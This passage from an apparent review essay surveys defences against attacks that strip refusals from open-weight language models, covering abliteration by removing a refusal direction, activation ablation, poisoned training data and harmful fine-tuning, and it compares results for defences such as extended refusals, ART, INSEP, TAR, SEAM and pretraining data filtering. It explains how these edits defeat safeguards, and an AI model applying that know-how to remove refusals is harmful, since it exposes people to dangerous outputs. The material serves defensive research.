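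Someone who can inspect the model file can often do better. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change it. If the developer publishes the hash of the original model, an operator can check that its copy still matches. A digital signature lets the operator confirm that the hash came from the developer, so an attacker can't replace both the file and its hash unnoticed.

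This hash check detects orthogonalization if someone edits the file after the developer publishes it, but it can't detect poisoned training data, because the developer published the model already poisoned. A hash of the stored file also can't detect activation ablation or changes to the weights in memory, so the operator would have to check the running software as well.

| Defence | Poisoned training data | Orthogonalized file put on someone's server | Ablation program put on someone's server | Owner's edit to a downloaded copy |
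|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the training data | Can catch it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Proof that the supplier trained as agreed | Misses it | Catches it if checked again | Misses it | Irrelevant |
| Hash of the stored model | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it | Irrelevant |
| Separate filter on the answers | May catch the harm | May catch the harm | May catch the harm | Owner can leave it out |

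The second and third columns show that a defender needs to know both that someone has attacked the model itself and which part of the running system to inspect. In the last column, the person making the edit owns the downloaded copy, so a hash would only confirm that he had made the edit he intended. The developer can hinder him only through the weights it releases, so the remaining defences all change the model before release.

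### Spreading refusal out

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusals are easy to remove because they are short and formulaic. If a model nearly always begins with something like "I cannot provide", training may concentrate refusal in a signal that is easy to find. They therefore trained models to give longer refusals, which describe the topic neutrally, clearly decline, and then give the ethical reasons for declining. The training set paired 4,289 harmful prompts with these longer refusals and 5,711 harmless prompts with ordinary answers.

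They removed the refusal direction from three models, with and without this training, and asked 550 harmful questions. Another language model judged the answers.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | After the edit | Refusals, extended training | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

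The training lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. Editing the trained models lowered them by 4.6 points for Llama-2 and 5.2 for the smaller Qwen model, but by only 0.5 for the larger one. In two of the three models, the edits noticeably reduced general ability and still produced few harmful answers. A defender would want this result in the third game, where the attacker may use only edits that reduce general ability by at most $\delta$.

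*INSEP* criticises this kind of defence for leaving harmful and harmless requests easy to distinguish inside the model, so that an attacker can find another usable direction. Abu Shairah and colleagues partly addressed this by calculating new directions from the trained models and testing candidates from many layers and positions. But each of their edits removed a single direction based on averages, and newer methods use more information or remove several directions. According to *INSEP*, one of these methods defeated representation rerouting, a general safety defence that had withstood the removal of a single direction. The results in the table are therefore strong evidence that the defence resists the original edit, but weaker evidence that it resists direct edits in general.

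A developer can also try to hide the direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) does this by editing the weights before release. The edit replaces the activations that trigger refusal with random substitutes, called aliases, and adjusts later parts of the model to read them correctly. On Llama-3 8B, this raised the refusal score after an attack by only 2.16 points. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the score by 14.70 points, with a larger loss of general ability. However, Gemma's rate of harmful output stayed about the same as without the defence, possibly because the extra refusals mostly replaced answers that were already harmless.

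Truong's method is also a direct edit, but the developer makes it to protect the model. A defender therefore can't tell from the operation alone whether anything is wrong.

### Training against the edit

A defender can also make the attack part of training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents one version, called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each step, the training program removes a refusal direction from a temporary copy of the model and measures how likely that copy is to produce harmful answers. It then changes the real model to make those answers less likely after the same edit. A second objective preserves the model's ordinary refusals.

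In Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the model's refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%. A model that still answers about half of harmful requests after an attack is poorly protected. Kuo and colleagues present ART only as an initial approach.

*INSEP* instead aims to make the direction uninformative. Let $p$ be the amount of a request's activation that lies along the refusal direction. The method measures how well $p$ separates harmful requests from harmless ones:

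$d = \dfrac{(\text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}\,p - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}\,p)^2}{\text{variance}_{\text{harmful}}\,p + \text{variance}_{\text{harmless}}\,p}$

If the averages are 8 and 2 and each variance is 2, then $d$ is 36/4, or 9. If training moves the averages to 5.5 and 4.5 without changing the variances, $d$ falls to 1/4. Scaling down all the activations wouldn't lower $d$, because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

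Deleting the distinction between harmful and harmless requests would also reduce $d$, but the model would then have no basis for refusing. The training therefore also requires the model to keep refusing what it refused before, keep answering what it answered before, and refuse even when an attacker has supplied the first words of a helpful answer. Each training step focuses on the requests that are still easiest to tell apart. If the training succeeds, the model can still refuse after this direction is removed.

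The team compared this defence with six others on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used five attacks, four of which edited the weights, and repeated the training and the attacks with different random starting points. *INSEP* had the best average score on all eight models. The score included answer quality because a harm classifier will count gibberish as safe, so a defence that merely breaks the model can look effective. Similarly, Hossain notes in *TamperBench* that an attack may stop a model from refusing but also leave it unable to give useful answers.

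These are the broadest tests of defences against refusal edits so far, but the team that designed the defence also ran them. An attacker who studies the defence may find something it doesn't cover, as attackers have with earlier defences. The team also left out harmful fine-tuning, which it regards as a separate threat.

### Does resistance to fine-tuning carry over?

Researchers built safeguards against fine-tuning before they began to design safeguards against refusal edits. The earlier safeguards might not resist edits, although a defender might hope they would if attacks on the model itself form one category. Two of them illustrate why they might fail.

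Tampering attack resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model to remain safe after them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced the method, reports that people could still fine-tune the protected models for harmless purposes, with economics texts as the example. SEAM instead makes the gradient for harmful answers point against the gradient for ordinary ones, so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model.

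If $g_h$ is the gradient of the error on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the error on ordinary answers, a small fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ towards harmful answers changes the error on ordinary answers by about

$-\eta\,(g_h \cdot g_b)$

With $g_h$ = (2, 1), $g_b$ = (−2, 1) and $\eta$ = 0.1, the dot product is −3, so one gradient step raises the error on ordinary answers by about 0.3. An attacker who keeps taking these steps makes the model worse overall. Removing a refusal direction takes no gradient steps, so it doesn't trigger this defense.

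Kuo and colleagues tested both safeguards on Llama-3.1 8B with BeaverTails, a public set of harmful requests. They removed refusal directions from the weights and, separately, tried forcing the answer to begin with a helpful phrase. The table gives the share of requests that produced harmful answers.

| Safeguard | No attack | Forced opening | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training only | 13% | 20% | 85% |
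| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |

SEAM gave little protection against the edit. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the edit succeeded 96% of the time with SEAM and 97% without it. TAR did much better on BeaverTails, but the protected model scored only 47.4 on MMLU, compared with 68.0 for the ordinary model, so some of its apparent resistance may come from being less capable. The evidence for TAR is also inconsistent. For a third set of requests, the paper gives the edit's success rate as 33% in one table and 77% in another, for what appears to be the same test.

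The rates are upper estimates in one respect, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. They report that a much smaller search achieved most of the same success, so the size of the search doesn't account for the result.

A second evaluation from 2026, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, reached the same conclusion on other models. It tested Qwen3.5 9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. One set of attacks combined malicious system prompts with forced openings, and the other ablated refusal in the model's internal representations. Both substantially increased the rate of harmful answers, which showed that safeguards designed against fine-tuning remained brittle against attacks that involved no training.

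There is less evidence on whether resistance to the edit also protects against fine-tuning, but it too suggests that resistance doesn't transfer. In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1 8B, ART lowered the edit's success rate by 34 percentage points but didn't change that of fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR gave some protection against both, although fine-tuning still succeeded 43% of the time and the edit 67%.

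Training against a broader simulated attacker might help. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal train a model against a second network that learns to produce harmful low-rank changes to the model's weights, meaning changes built from only a few directions. They designed this method to defend against fine-tuning, but orthogonalization's rank-one change is also low-rank, so the second network could in principle produce a similar change. Testing the method on refusal edits would show whether the same training can protect against them too.

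These results count against treating the third category as a single problem with a single solution. A developer who tested only fine-tuning would have greatly overestimated how well SEAM protects an open-weight model. But the older categories have the same limitation. Barreno and colleagues class both disguising advertisements and flooding an inbox as exploratory attacks, yet matching misspelled words helps only against the first. A category based on access is still useful because it reminds the developer that someone who can change the weights can do so in several ways. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly recommends testing attacks on prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

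### Leaving the knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues attribute the failures to harmful abilities that the safeguards leave in place. A model may have learned these abilities in pretraining and only need to stop refusing, whereas safeguards against fine-tuning assume that an attacker must teach them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. This substantially increased the models' dangerous abilities in biochemistry and computer attacks, and the increase was greater in larger models. Removing refusal therefore matters more in a larger model, even when it is equally easy to remove from a smaller one.

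Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. An edit that stops a model from refusing can't reveal facts the model never learned. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood far more fine-tuning than the unlearned models that Che and colleagues tested. It seems much harder to remove knowledge from a model than to keep it out of the training data.

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect models already released. It also works only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Helping a man track his former partner or writing a convincing fraudulent email requires no such knowledge, and removing everything relevant to those requests would make the model useless for ordinary work. Even for specialised subjects, an attacker may be able to find the missing documents and put them in the prompt.

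Where filtering works, the developer doesn't need to know whether an attacker will use a prompt, poison the safety training or edit the weights, because none of these methods provides the missing knowledge unless the attacker supplies it.
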